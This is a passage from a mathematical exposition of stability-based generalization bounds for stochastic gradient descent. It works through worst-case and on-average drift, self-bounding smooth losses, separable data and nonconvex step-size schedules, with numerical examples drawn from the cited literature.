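For decreasing step sizes, $\big(\sum\eta_t^2\big)^{1/2}$ replaces $\eta\sqrt T$ and $\sum\eta_t$ replaces $\eta T$. The fixed-order theorem assumes that the step sizes never increase. By the triangle inequality, all these bounds also hold for averages of the iterates.

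The two terms are equal at $T=n^2$, or $n$ passes through the data, and $\sqrt T$ is larger before that. Five passes over 10,000 examples with $G=1$ and $\eta=0.01$ give a bound of 4.57 on the drift. Reducing the bound below 0.1 with the same number of passes requires a step size of about 0.0002.

In the first pass, SGD with replacement does somewhat better, because the runs are identical until the first hit. The probability of any hit is at most $T/n$, so for $T\le n$

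$$\mathbb E\,\delta_T\le\frac Tn\cdot2G\eta\sqrt T+\frac{2G\eta T}n.$$

Bassily and colleagues prove a similar bound by averaging first, conditional on at least one hit. They finish by completing the square, which gives a second term of $\frac{4G}n\sum\eta_t$, but they state it as $\frac{2G}n\sum\eta_t$. The comparison argument proves the smaller value from the same recursion, so their theorem is still correct.

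In a single pass in random order, the learner uses the changed example at most once, at a uniformly random step $i$. Averaging the bound $2G\eta\sqrt{T-i}$ over $i$ gives about $\frac43G\eta T^{3/2}/n$. For $n=T=10{,}000$, $G=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, that is 0.13, compared with 0.2 when the changed example comes first. Bassily and colleagues bound the average with Cauchy-Schwarz and get $\sqrt2$ in place of $\frac43$.

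Their Theorem 3.3 also has a high-probability part, with a failure probability of $e^{-n/2}$. The proof needs the number of hits to stay below $T/n+\sqrt T$ and treats this number as if it had Gaussian tails, but counts of rare events have heavier tails. For $T=n=10{,}000$, the chance of exceeding the threshold is of order $10^{-161}$, while $e^{-n/2}$ is about $10^{-2171}$. Both are negligible, but a proof that reuses the step should use Bernstein's inequality, which gives a failure probability of at most $e^{-3\sqrt T/8}$ for $T\le n^2$.

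### What the $\sqrt T$ term costs

To bound the excess risk, add the optimization error. Suppose that the minimizers of the training loss and of the expected loss lie within distance $D$ of the starting point, and that SGD samples with replacement and returns the average of its iterates. The expected excess risk is then at most

$$2G^2\eta\sqrt T+\frac{2G^2\eta T}n+\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}2.$$

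The usual choice for one pass is $\eta=D/(G\sqrt n)$ and $T=n$. The first term is then $2GD$ for every $n$. This bound is vacuous, because even the untrained starting point has excess risk at most $GD$.

A smaller step size helps. For a given $T$, the best constant $\eta$ makes the bound equal to

$$2GD\sqrt{\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1n+\frac1{4T}}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $G=D=1$ this gives the following values.

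| Steps | Passes | Best step size | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1 | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.20 |
| $10^5$ | 10 | $8.8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.11 |
| $10^6$ | 100 | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.066 |
| $10^8$ | 10,000 | $3.5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.028 |

One pass gives a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. The optimal rate, $1/\sqrt n$, requires $T$ of order $n^2$ and a step size of order $n^{-3/2}$. For smooth losses, the corresponding bound is already 0.0173 after one pass.

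SGD needs $n^2$ gradient evaluations, while full-batch descent needs $n^3$ because each step uses all $n$ gradients. Taking the examples in a fixed order also works with $n^2$ single-example steps. The optimization bound for a fixed order contains a term of about $nG^2\eta/2$, which is $n$ times the corresponding term for random sampling, but it is still of order $1/\sqrt n$ when $\eta$ is of order $n^{-3/2}$. As Bassily and colleagues point out, the guarantee then needs no reshuffling or other randomness in the algorithm.

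They also remark that a constant step size cannot give the optimal rate when $T$ grows faster than $n^2$. This is true of the step size they use there, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Tn}$. But with a constant step size proportional to $\sqrt n/T$, the bound keeps its optimal order and approaches $2GD/\sqrt n$ as $T$ grows.

Could a cleverer schedule of step sizes avoid the $n^2$ steps? Cauchy-Schwarz shows that it could not, as long as the proof uses these bounds. Suppose that the optimization term and the $\sqrt T$ term are both at most $KGD/\sqrt n$ for some constant $K$. With varying steps, these terms are $D^2/(2\sum\eta_t)$ and $2G^2(\sum\eta_t^2)^{1/2}$, so

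$$\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\ge\frac{D\sqrt n}{2KG},\qquad\Big(\sum_{t<T}\eta_t^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\frac{KD}{2G\sqrt n}.$$

The steps have to be large enough in total to reach the minimizer, but small enough in their squares to keep the runs together. Cauchy-Schwarz limits how far these two sums can differ: $\sum\eta_t\le\sqrt T\,(\sum\eta_t^2)^{1/2}$. Combining the three inequalities gives

$$T\ge\frac{n^2}{K^4}.$$

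For $K=3$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is at least 1.2 million steps, or 123 passes.

For gradients that are Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha<1/2$, Lei and Ying need about $n^{(2-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)}$ steps. This is again $n^2$ for the hinge loss, where $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=1/4$ it is $n^{1.4}$, or roughly 400,000 steps for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants.

A sharper bound on the worst-case drift would not remove the $n^2$-step requirement, because Bassily and colleagues' lower bounds match the upper bounds up to constants. These bounds do not show that SGD itself needs $n^2$ steps or overfits with fewer. The classical one-pass analysis, which does not use stability, gives a bound of $GD/\sqrt n$ after $n$ steps.

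## Replacing the worst-case gradient bound by the training loss

The bounds so far contain $G$, the largest gradient norm over all parameters and all examples. For least squares, with loss $\frac12(\langle w,x\rangle-y)^2$, the gradient is $(\langle w,x\rangle-y)x$. Its norm can grow without limit as $w$ grows, so $G$ is infinite unless training stays in a bounded region. For neural networks, $G$ can be finite but very large. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017) reports gradient norms of up to 78.7 for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Stability bounds contain $G^2$, which is about 6,200 when $G = 78.7$.

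Most gradients are much smaller than the worst-case bound $G$ once a model fits most of its examples. Lei and Ying therefore replace $G$ with the training loss during the run. Their argument gives only a weaker notion of stability, because a worst-case dataset can always contain an example that the model fits badly.

### Averaging over the replaced example

As in the proof that stability bounds the gap, let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by a fresh example $z'_i$. On-average model stability has a first-moment and a second-moment form:

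$$\Delta_1=\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i}\|A(S)-A(S^{(i)})\|\Big],\qquad\Delta_2=\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i}\|A(S)-A(S^{(i)})\|^2\Big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The expectations are over both the datasets and the algorithm's random choices. By Cauchy-Schwarz, $\Delta_1\le\Delta_2$. If $G$ is finite, the expected gap is at most $G\Delta_1$, by the same argument as for uniform stability. The second moment is larger, but by using it we can drop $G$.

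### Small loss means small gradient

Suppose that $f$ is nonnegative and $\beta$-smooth. Smoothness limits how far $f$ can rise above its tangent:

$$f(u)\le f(w)+\langle\nabla f(w),u-w\rangle+\frac\beta2\|u-w\|^2.$$

Take $u=w-\nabla f(w)/\beta$. The right-hand side becomes $f(w)-\|\nabla f(w)\|^2/(2\beta)$, and the left-hand side is at least zero, so

$$\|\nabla f(w)\|^2\le2\beta f(w).$$

This is the self-bounding property. It holds without convexity, and the parabola $\beta w^2/2$ attains equality. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, proved it with $4\beta$ in place of $2\beta$, because they bounded the change in slope by its largest value instead of integrating it.

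Adding a positive constant to the loss changes neither the gradients nor the training run, but it weakens the inequality. It therefore helps to subtract each example's smallest possible loss before applying the property. The hinge loss does not have this property, because with inputs of length 1 its gradient has norm 1 whenever the loss is above zero.

### From drift to the gap without $G$

Exchanging the names of $z_i$ and $z'_i$ in the identity behind the basic stability theorem gives

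$$\mathbb E\big[F(A(S))-F_S(A(S))\big]=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E\big[f(A(S^{(i)});z_i)-f(A(S);z_i)\big].$$

Write $d_i=A(S^{(i)})-A(S)$. By smoothness and Cauchy-Schwarz, each difference on the right is at most

$$\|\nabla f(A(S);z_i)\|\,\|d_i\|+\frac\beta2\|d_i\|^2.$$

The gradient is now at the trained model and at an example from its own training set, so the self-bounding property turns it into a training loss. Averaging over $i$, with one more use of Cauchy-Schwarz, gives

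$$\mathbb E\big[F(A(S))-F_S(A(S))\big]\le\sqrt{2\beta\,\mathbb E F_S(A(S))}\;\Delta_2+\frac\beta2\Delta_2^2.$$

Lei and Ying state this result with a free parameter in their Theorem 2(b). Choosing the best value of that parameter gives the form above. The square root takes the place of $G$, and it is 0.14 when $\beta=1$ and the training loss is 0.01.

The conversion can be quite accurate. In the first section's toy case, where training returns the mean of the data, replacing one number moves the mean by $(z'_i-z_i)/n$, so $\Delta_2=\sqrt2\,s/n$ for data with variance $s^2$. The bound is then about $1.4\,s^2/n$, while the true gap is $s^2/n$. The data need not lie in a bounded range.

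This is only an upper bound on the gap, whereas uniform stability bounds the gap's absolute value. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) derives the same conversion, up to constants, from a bound on how much information the trained parameters carry about each example.

### Bounding the drift by the training loss

Now let SGD sample with replacement, with convex, nonnegative, $\beta$-smooth losses and $\eta_t\le2/\beta$. Fix the position $i$ of the replaced example and let $\delta_t$ be the drift between the paired runs on $S$ and $S^{(i)}$. Ordinary steps are nonexpansive. At a hit,

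$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t+\eta_t\|\nabla f(w_t;z_i)-\nabla f(w'_t;z'_i)\|.$$

Square this using $(a+b)^2\le(1+p)a^2+(1+1/p)b^2$, the weighted inequality from the previous section. The squared norm of the gradient difference is at most twice the sum of the squared norms. By the self-bounding property, that is at most $4\beta\big(f(w_t;z_i)+f(w'_t;z'_i)\big)$. So at a hit

$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le(1+p)\delta_t^2+4\Big(1+\frac1p\Big)\beta\eta_t^2\big(f(w_t;z_i)+f(w'_t;z'_i)\big).$$

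The two losses have the same expectation, since each is the loss of a run on an example from its own training set. A hit has probability $1/n$ whatever happened before, and hence

$$\mathbb E\,\delta_{t+1}^2\le\Big(1+\frac pn\Big)\mathbb E\,\delta_t^2+\frac{8(1+1/p)\beta\eta_t^2}n\,\mathbb E f(w_t;z_i).$$

Next we average over $i$. The run on $S$ does not depend on which example we replace, so the individual losses average to $F_S(w_t)$. We cannot average in a worst-case proof, because the bound must hold even when we replace the example with the largest loss.

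Unrolling the recursion with $p=n/T$, which again keeps the total growth below $e$, gives

$$\Delta_2^2\le\frac{8e\beta}n\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)\sum_{t<T}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E F_S(w_t).$$

Lei and Ying give the version with general $p$ as the second part of their Theorem 3. The first part bounds the mean drift. Adding up the unsquared inequality and averaging in the same way gives

$$\Delta_1\le\frac{2\sqrt{2\beta}}n\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\,\mathbb E\sqrt{F_S(w_t)}.$$

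Take $n=T=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, and suppose that the training loss is 0.01 throughout. Then $\sum_t\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E F_S(w_t)=0.01$ and $\Delta_2^2\le4.3\times10^{-5}$.

| Argument | Bound on drift | Bound on expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, $G=1$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First moment, $G=1$ | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Second moment, no $G$ | 0.0066 | 0.00095 |

The second-moment bound on the drift is larger than the first-moment bound, but the conversion more than offsets the difference. The drift and the conversion each depend on the square root of the training loss, so the bound on the gap is roughly proportional to the loss. In this example, it is tighter than the worst-case bound only if the loss is below about 0.21.

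Real runs start with a higher loss. If the loss averages 0.1 over the run and ends at 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.0032. A practitioner can estimate these expectations from the training curve, but only after training.

The comparison argument gives a somewhat better constant than the choice $p=n/T$. After applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the product of the drift and the gradient difference, it yields

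$$\Delta_2\le\sqrt{8\beta}\,\bigg[\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t<T}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E F_S(w_t)\Big)^{1/2}+\frac1n\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\sqrt{\mathbb E F_S(w_t)}\bigg].$$

In the example this is 0.0057 instead of 0.0066. After 100 passes at the same loss, it is 0.31 instead of 0.47.

With reshuffled data or a fixed order, whether SGD hits the changed example at step $t$ is no longer independent of the past. The first-moment bound still works if we replace $F_S(w_t)$ with the loss on the example that SGD is about to use, because summing over $i$ counts every step exactly once.

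### Where the factor $1+T/n$ comes from

In the linear-loss example, which makes the worst-case bound exact, the drift is $2G\eta N$, where $N$ is the number of hits. $N$ has mean $T/n$ and variance very close to $T/n$, so

$$\mathbb E N^2\approx\frac Tn+\Big(\frac Tn\Big)^2=\frac Tn\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big).$$

The mean squared drift is then $4G^2\eta^2\frac Tn(1+\frac Tn)$. Replacing the squared gradients in the general bound by $G^2$ gives a value $e$ times as large. The factor $1+T/n$ therefore comes from real variation in the number of hits.

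Early in training, the variance of the number of hits is much larger than the squared mean. After 100 steps on 10,000 examples, the mean number of hits is 0.01 but the root-mean-square number is 0.1, because most runs have had no hit and about one in a hundred has had one. After many passes, the squared mean is much larger than the variance, and the two measures of drift agree.

Averaging gradients over a batch reduces only the variance. The proof above does not cover batches sampled with replacement, because one batch may contain the changed example several times. Lei, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Stability and Generalization for Minibatch SGD and Local SGD*, count those appearances with a binomial variable and bound the mean and the variance separately. For batches of size $b\ge2$ they get

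$$\Delta_2^2\le\frac{16\beta}n\Big(\frac1b+\frac Tn\Big)\sum_{t<T}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E F_S(w_t).$$

In the example with $b=100$ and the same 10,000 steps, the drift bound is 0.0040. Larger batches barely lower it, because what remains comes from the mean term. Similarly, when several machines train separately and average their parameters, adding machines reduces only the variance term.

For strongly convex losses, Lei and colleagues show that $\Delta_1$ stays of order $1/(\lambda n)$ for any number of steps, even without the projection that Hardt and colleagues used.

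### A rate of $1/n$ when some model has zero loss

To turn the drift bound into a rate, we need to know how large the training losses are. The same self-bounding property answers this. Let $w^*$ minimize the expected loss $F$, let $D=\|w_0-w^*\|$, and use a constant step $\eta\le1/(2\beta)$. Expanding the squared distance to $w^*$ and using convexity gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le\|w_t-w^*\|^2+\eta^2\|\nabla f(w_t;z_{i_t})\|^2-2\eta\big(f(w_t;z_{i_t})-f(w^*;z_{i_t})\big).$$

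The squared-gradient term is at most $2\beta\eta^2f(w_t;z_{i_t})\le\eta f(w_t;z_{i_t})$, which cancels half of the decrease. Rearranging, telescoping and taking expectations leaves

$$\eta\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E F_S(w_t)\le D^2+2\eta TF(w^*).$$

If $F(w^*)=0$, the expected training losses over the entire run add up to at most $D^2/\eta$, however long the run lasts. The drift bound becomes

$$\Delta_2^2\le\frac{8e\beta\eta D^2}n\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big).$$

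For $T=n$ and $\eta=1/(2\beta)$ this is $8eD^2/n$. The conversion also implies $\mathbb E F\le2\,\mathbb E F_S+\beta\Delta_2^2$, because $\sqrt{2\beta x}\,\Delta_2\le x+\frac\beta2\Delta_2^2$ for any $x\ge0$. Apply this to every iterate and average. The mean training loss is at most $2\beta D^2/n$, so the averaged iterate $\bar w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E F(\bar w)\le\frac{(4+8e)\beta D^2}n\approx\frac{26\,\beta D^2}n.$$

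With $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=D=1$, that is 0.0026. The loss at the starting point can be as high as 0.5.

Stability bounds that use $G$ cannot reach this rate. Their stability term is $2G^2\eta T/n$, and the optimization term here is $D^2/(\eta T)$. The product of these terms is $2G^2D^2/n$ whatever the value of $\eta T$, so their sum is at least $2\sqrt2\,GD/\sqrt n$, or 0.028 for $G=D=1$.

When $F(w^*)$ is positive, Theorem 4 of Lei and Ying interpolates between the two regimes. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ and about $n$ steps, the excess risk is of order $(1+F(w^*))/\sqrt n$. Lei and colleagues adapt the step size to $F(w^*)$ and get $\sqrt{F(w^*)/n}$ when $F(w^*)\ge1/n$, and $1/n$ below that. For $F(w^*)=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, adapting the step size lowers the excess risk from 0.01 to 0.001. $F(w^*)$ is unknown in advance, though, and a step size chosen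 without it keeps the order in $n$ but loses some of the gain from a small $F(w^*)$.

The tuned step size also limits how much batching can speed up training. The number of steps falls in proportion to the batch size only until the batch size reaches about $\sqrt{nF(w^*)}/(2\beta)$, which is 5 in this example.

Srebro and colleagues had already obtained both rates without stability, for exact minimizers up to logarithmic factors and for SGD in a single pass. Stability extends the rates to SGD that reuses its data. Srebro and colleagues also show that smoothness matters: for linear models with bounded parameters in unlimited dimension, the excess risk of a nonsmooth loss such as the hinge loss can be of order $1/\sqrt n$ even when some model has zero loss. Lei and Ying's results for gradients that are Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$ are consistent with this. When $F(w^*)=0$, they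 get a rate of $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ after about $n^{2/(1+\alpha)}$ steps, which is $1/n$ after $n$ steps for smooth losses ($\alpha=1$) but only $1/\sqrt n$ after $n^2$ steps for the hinge loss ($\alpha=0$).

### Starting from a good model

Kuzborskij and Lampert had earlier proved a bound that depends on the starting point. They study a single pass through shuffled data, so each example is new when SGD reaches it. When SGD reaches the changed example, the expected gradient norm is therefore at most $\mathbb E\|\nabla F(w_t)\|+\sigma$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients.

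Two familiar steps control the sum of the first terms. Each update lowers $F$ by an amount proportional to $\eta_t\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2$, apart from noise, so telescoping bounds $\sum\eta_t\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2$ by a multiple of $F(w_0)-F(w^*)$. Cauchy-Schwarz then gives

$$\sum_t\eta_t\|\nabla F(w_t)\|\le\Big(\sum_t\eta_t\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_t\eta_t\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For steps $\eta_t=c/\sqrt t$ and a convex loss, the resulting bound on the gap is, up to factors that depend on $G$ and $\beta$,

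$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,(F(w_0)-F(w^*))}\;T^{1/4}}n+\frac{c\,\sigma\sqrt T}n.$$

With a good starting point, the first term is close to zero. If the gradients also have no noise, SGD has nothing to learn and is perfectly stable, which a worst-case bound cannot show. But the second term has the same order in $T$ and $n$ as the worst-case bound, with $\sigma$ replacing one factor of $G$. Since $\sigma$ is constant for the whole run, it does not shrink as the training loss falls. Lei and Ying point out that this bound therefore cannot give a rate of $1/n$ even when $F(w^*)=0$.

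Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest using their bound to choose a starting point from $K$ models trained on other tasks. In the convex case, this means picking the model with the lowest loss on the new training data, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{\log K/n}$ to the bound. For ten models and 10,000 examples, $\sqrt{\log K/n}$ is about 0.015.

Even assuming finite variance can be too strong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, allow gradient noise with infinite variance, and for nonsmooth losses they average the change in gradients rather than in parameters. The tightness of such bounds is also an open problem, and *Stability of SGD* (2021) calls for lower bounds on average stability that also depend on the data.

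### Separable data

Suppose that a linear classifier can separate the two classes: some unit vector $u$ satisfies $y\langle u,x\rangle\ge\gamma$ for all examples, with inputs of length at most 1. The logistic loss then gets arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so no minimizer $w^*$ exists and $D$ has no finite value. A nearby substitute is $w=(\ln T/\gamma)\,u$, whose loss is at most $1/T$ on every example. With this point in place of $w^*$ and $w_0=0$, the telescoping argument gives

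$$\eta\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E F_S(w_t)\le\Big(\frac{\ln T}\gamma\Big)^2+2\eta.$$

*Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (Schliserman and Koren, 2022) combines this kind of estimate with a stronger self-bounding property. For the logistic loss, the gradient norm is at most the loss. At a loss of 0.01, the gradient norm is therefore at most 0.01, while the general self-bounding property with $\beta=1/4$ gives a bound of about 0.07.

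They also replace the changed example with a dummy whose loss is always zero. At a hit, one run then stands still and the other moves by at most $\eta f(w_t;z_i)$. Averaging over $i$ bounds the mean drift by

$$\frac\eta n\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E F_S(w_t)\le\frac1n\bigg[\Big(\frac{\ln T}\gamma\Big)^2+2\eta\bigg].$$

Leaving an example out instead of replacing it introduces a factor of two in the conversion, so the gap is at most $2G$ times this. The comparison below uses $G=1$, $\gamma=\eta=1/2$ and $n=10{,}000$.

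| Steps | Worst-case bound on gap | Bound for separable data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.15 |

Longer training hardly loosens the bound, because the training loss falls almost as fast as the number of steps grows. The expected loss on new data is of order $(\ln T)^2/(\gamma^2T)+(\ln T)^2/(\gamma^2n)$. Schliserman and Koren note that Lei and Ying's bounds grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps in this setting, because Lei and Ying use only the weaker self-bounding property.

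If the loss instead decays like $m^{-k}$ as the margin $m$ grows, a point with small loss lies much farther away. The bound is then best after about $n$ steps, when it is of order $n^{-k/(k+2)}$, and more training makes it worse. For such losses, Schliserman and Koren show that stopping early gives a better guarantee than the known bounds for the direction in which training eventually converges.

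*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) uses the second-moment version of this leave-one-out stability for a method that computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point.

### What averaging gives up

The average drift can be small even when one example has a large effect. For example, if the loss is $\frac12(w-z)^2$, $\eta=0.01$, and one of 10,000 numbers is 100 while the rest are near zero, using that number once moves $w$ by about 1. Averaged over which example we replace, it contributes only 0.0001 to the mean drift and 0.01 to the root-mean-square drift. The expected gap depends on the average, but differential privacy must also protect the person who contributed the 100.

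High-probability bounds do not follow directly from on-average stability, because McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on the effect of every possible replacement, which on-average stability does not provide. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026), which extends the method to momentum, therefore proves its bounds in expectation. Lei and Ying give an extension to high-probability bounds, but it requires additional arguments.

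When modest confidence is enough, we can apply Markov's inequality to the excess risk, which is never negative. In the example with zero achievable loss, the trained model's expected loss on new data averages at most 0.0026 over datasets, so it is below 0.026 for at least nine datasets in ten.

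## Nonconvex losses: controlling compound growth

Neural networks usually have nonconvex losses. Without convexity, even an ordinary step can push the paired runs apart. If the loss is $\beta$-smooth, the triangle inequality limits how far:

$$\|U(u)-U(v)\|\le\|u-v\|+\eta\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|\le(1+\eta\beta)\|u-v\|.$$

The factor $1+\eta\beta$ is exact for $f(w)=-\beta w^2/2$, where gradient steps from the two sides of a hilltop lead in opposite directions.

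Growth of this kind is proportional to the existing distance, so it compounds. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=10$, each step can stretch the distance by a factor of 1.1, and 1,000 steps can stretch it by $1.1^{1000}\approx e^{95}$. If hits have probability $1/n$, the linear recursion gives

$$\mathbb E\,\delta_T\le\frac{2G}{\beta n}\big((1+\eta\beta)^T-1\big).$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $G=1$ this passes 1 after 114 steps, about one percent of a single pass.

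The gradient bound also limits growth in the distance between the runs to $2G\eta=0.02$ per step, so they are at most 20 apart after 1,000 steps and cannot separate by a factor of $e^{95}$. But neither bound is useful for a loss between 0 and 1.

The total stretch is at most $\exp(\beta\sum_t\eta_t)$. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that this bound stays polynomial in $T$ only if the step sizes sum to order $\log T$. Proofs for nonconvex losses therefore usually assume steps of order $1/t$.

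### Waiting for the first hit

Theorem 3.12 of Hardt and colleagues covers losses, convex or not, that take values in $[0,1]$, are $\beta$-smooth and have gradients bounded by $G$. The steps must be nonincreasing and satisfy $\eta_t\le c/t$, numbered from $t=1$. The proof uses the fact that the runs are identical until they first sample the changed example, which usually happens late enough for the steps to have become small.

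Pick a time $t_0\le n$. The probability of a hit in the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, by a union bound for sampling with replacement and exactly for a random order. If there is such an early hit, we give up on the drift and use only that the loss changes by at most 1. Let $I$ be 1 if there is no early hit and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb E|f(w_T;z)-f(w'_T;z)|\le\frac{t_0}n+G\,\mathbb E[I\,\delta_T].$$

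When $I=1$, the drift is zero after step $t_0$. From then on an ordinary step multiplies it by at most $1+\beta\eta_t$, and a hit adds at most $2G\eta_t$. The product form of Grönwall's lemma gives

$$I\,\delta_T\le\sum_{\substack{t>t_0\\ t\text{ a hit}}}2G\eta_t\prod_{s=t+1}^T(1+\beta\eta_s).$$

With $\eta_s\le c/s$ and $1+x\le e^x$, the product is at most

$$\exp\Big(\beta c\sum_{s=t+1}^T\frac1s\Big)\le\Big(\frac Tt\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

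Each step is a hit with probability $1/n$, so taking expectations and comparing the sum with an integral gives

$$\mathbb E[I\,\delta_T]\le\frac{2Gc}n\,T^{\beta c}\sum_{t>t_0}t^{-\beta c-1}\le\frac{2G}{\beta n}\Big(\frac T{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

Altogether,

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{t_0}n+\frac{2G^2}{\beta n}\Big(\frac T{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

A larger $t_0$ makes an early hit more likely but leaves less time for growth. Write $q=\beta c$. Setting the derivative with respect to $t_0$ to zero gives

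$$t_0=(2cG^2)^{\frac1{q+1}}\,T^{\frac q{q+1}}.$$

At this value the second term equals $t_0/(qn)$, so

$$\varepsilon\le\Big(1+\frac1q\Big)\frac{t_0}n=\frac{1+1/q}n\,(2cG^2)^{\frac1{q+1}}\,T^{\frac q{q+1}}.$$

Rounding $t_0$ up to a whole number adds at most $1/n$ to the bound. If the formula gives $t_0>n$, the bound exceeds 1, so it is true but uninformative.

The published theorem has $n-1$ in place of $n$, because Hardt and colleagues keep a factor of $1-1/n$ in the exponent and drop it only at the end. They also condition on zero drift at $t_0$ and then use $1/n$ as the probability of a hit at each later step. This isn't quite right for shuffled data, because if there is no hit in the first $t_0$ steps, the probability of a hit at each remaining step of the first pass rises to $1/(n-t_0)$. Multiplying by $I$ instead of conditioning avoids the problem, because the probability of both no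 early hit and a hit at step $t$ is at most $1/n$.

Take $\beta=10$, $c=0.1$, $G=1$, $T=50{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$. Then $q=1$, $t_0=\sqrt{0.2\times50{,}000}=100$, and the bound is $2\times100/10{,}000=0.02$.

Without the first-hit argument, the bound would be 1.0. Half of that comes from the first step. A hit there moves the runs 0.2 apart, and the later steps can stretch this by a factor of 25,000, to a distance of 5,000. Such a hit has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so it contributes 0.5 to the expected drift. The same event can contribute at most 0.0001 to the expected loss difference.

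The self-bounding property does not need convexity, so the training loss can replace $G$ here too. For on-average model stability, Lei and Ying give the recursion

$$\Delta_{2,t+1}^2\le\Big(1+\frac pn\Big)(1+\beta\eta_t)^2\Delta_{2,t}^2+\frac{8(1+1/p)\beta\eta_t^2}n\,\mathbb E F_S(w_t)$$

for any $p>0$, where $\Delta_{2,t}$ is the root-mean-square drift at step $t$. The stretch is the same as before, so early hits can still dominate the bound.

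### What the small steps cost

Steps of at most $c/t$ can move the parameters no farther than

$$G\sum_{t\le T}\frac ct\le cG(1+\ln T).$$

In the example, that is about 1.2, while a constant step of 0.01 could move them up to 500. A larger $c$ lets them move farther, but $c$ also appears in the exponent of the stability bound.

| $c$ | $t_0$ | Bound on change in loss | Farthest the parameters can move |
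|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.0024 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 8,200 | 0.99 | 5.9 |

Training longer hardly helps, because at $c=0.1$ doubling the reach to 2.4 would take about 6.8 billion steps, and by then the stability bound is far above 1.

The order of the steps matters as well as their sum. If we spread the same total step size evenly over the 50,000 steps, the bound is 1.8, and still slightly above 1 with the first-hit argument. Decreasing steps do better because most of the movement happens early, when a hit is unlikely to have occurred.

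Weight decay lowers the expansion factor to $1+\eta(\beta-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength (Lemma 4.2 of Hardt and colleagues). In the example, $\lambda=5$ would reduce the bound from 0.02 to 0.004, but $\lambda=0.01$ would barely change it.

Steps of order $1/t$ are slow in practice. When Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 image collection, it trained faster and reached better accuracy with steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ than with steps of order $1/t$. Some proofs allow larger steps by adding noise to the updates. Others assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large whenever the loss is well above its minimum. This condition rules out poor local minima, so it removes much of what makes nonconvex training difficult.

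### Bounds for a whole trajectory

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, use the first-hit argument to bound the largest generalization gap along a training run, rather than the gap at one chosen step. They study SGD with projection onto a ball of radius $R$. After an early hit the drift is at most $2R$, which takes the place of the limit on the loss. The drift at step $k$ therefore satisfies

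$$\mathbb E\,\delta_k\le\frac{2Rt_0}n+\frac{2G}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac k{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

Choosing $t_0$ to make the two terms roughly equal gives

$$\mathbb E\,\delta_k\le\frac{4R}{n-1}\Big(\frac G{\beta R}\Big)^{\frac1{\beta c+1}}k^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}.$$

Their Lemma 3.2 then sums these bounds over all steps and multiplies by $G$ to measure the stability of the whole set of iterates. With $R=1$ and the numbers from the example, the drift bound at the last step is 0.028, but the sum over 50,000 steps is about 940.

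Fixing $t_0$ for the final step avoids the sum. If there is no early hit, the bound on the drift grows with $k$, so its final value also bounds the drift at every earlier step. If there is an early hit, $2R$ bounds the drift at every step. The expected largest drift along the run is therefore also at most 0.028. Each iterate of one run then has an iterate of the other run within that largest drift, which is all the stability condition requires.

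Even so, training must be very stable for the bound to be useful, because Tuci and colleagues' final bounds depend on the cube root of the stability parameter. A stability parameter of 0.028 has a cube root of 0.30, which is then multiplied by a factor above 1 that measures the trajectory's geometric complexity.

### When only the average loss is convex

Bounding the growth by a factor of $1+\eta\beta$ at every step assumes that every example pushes the runs apart. If the training loss $F_S$ is convex, some examples must pull them together. Lei and Ying use this by averaging the expanded squared distance over the random index, as mentioned for nonsmooth losses.

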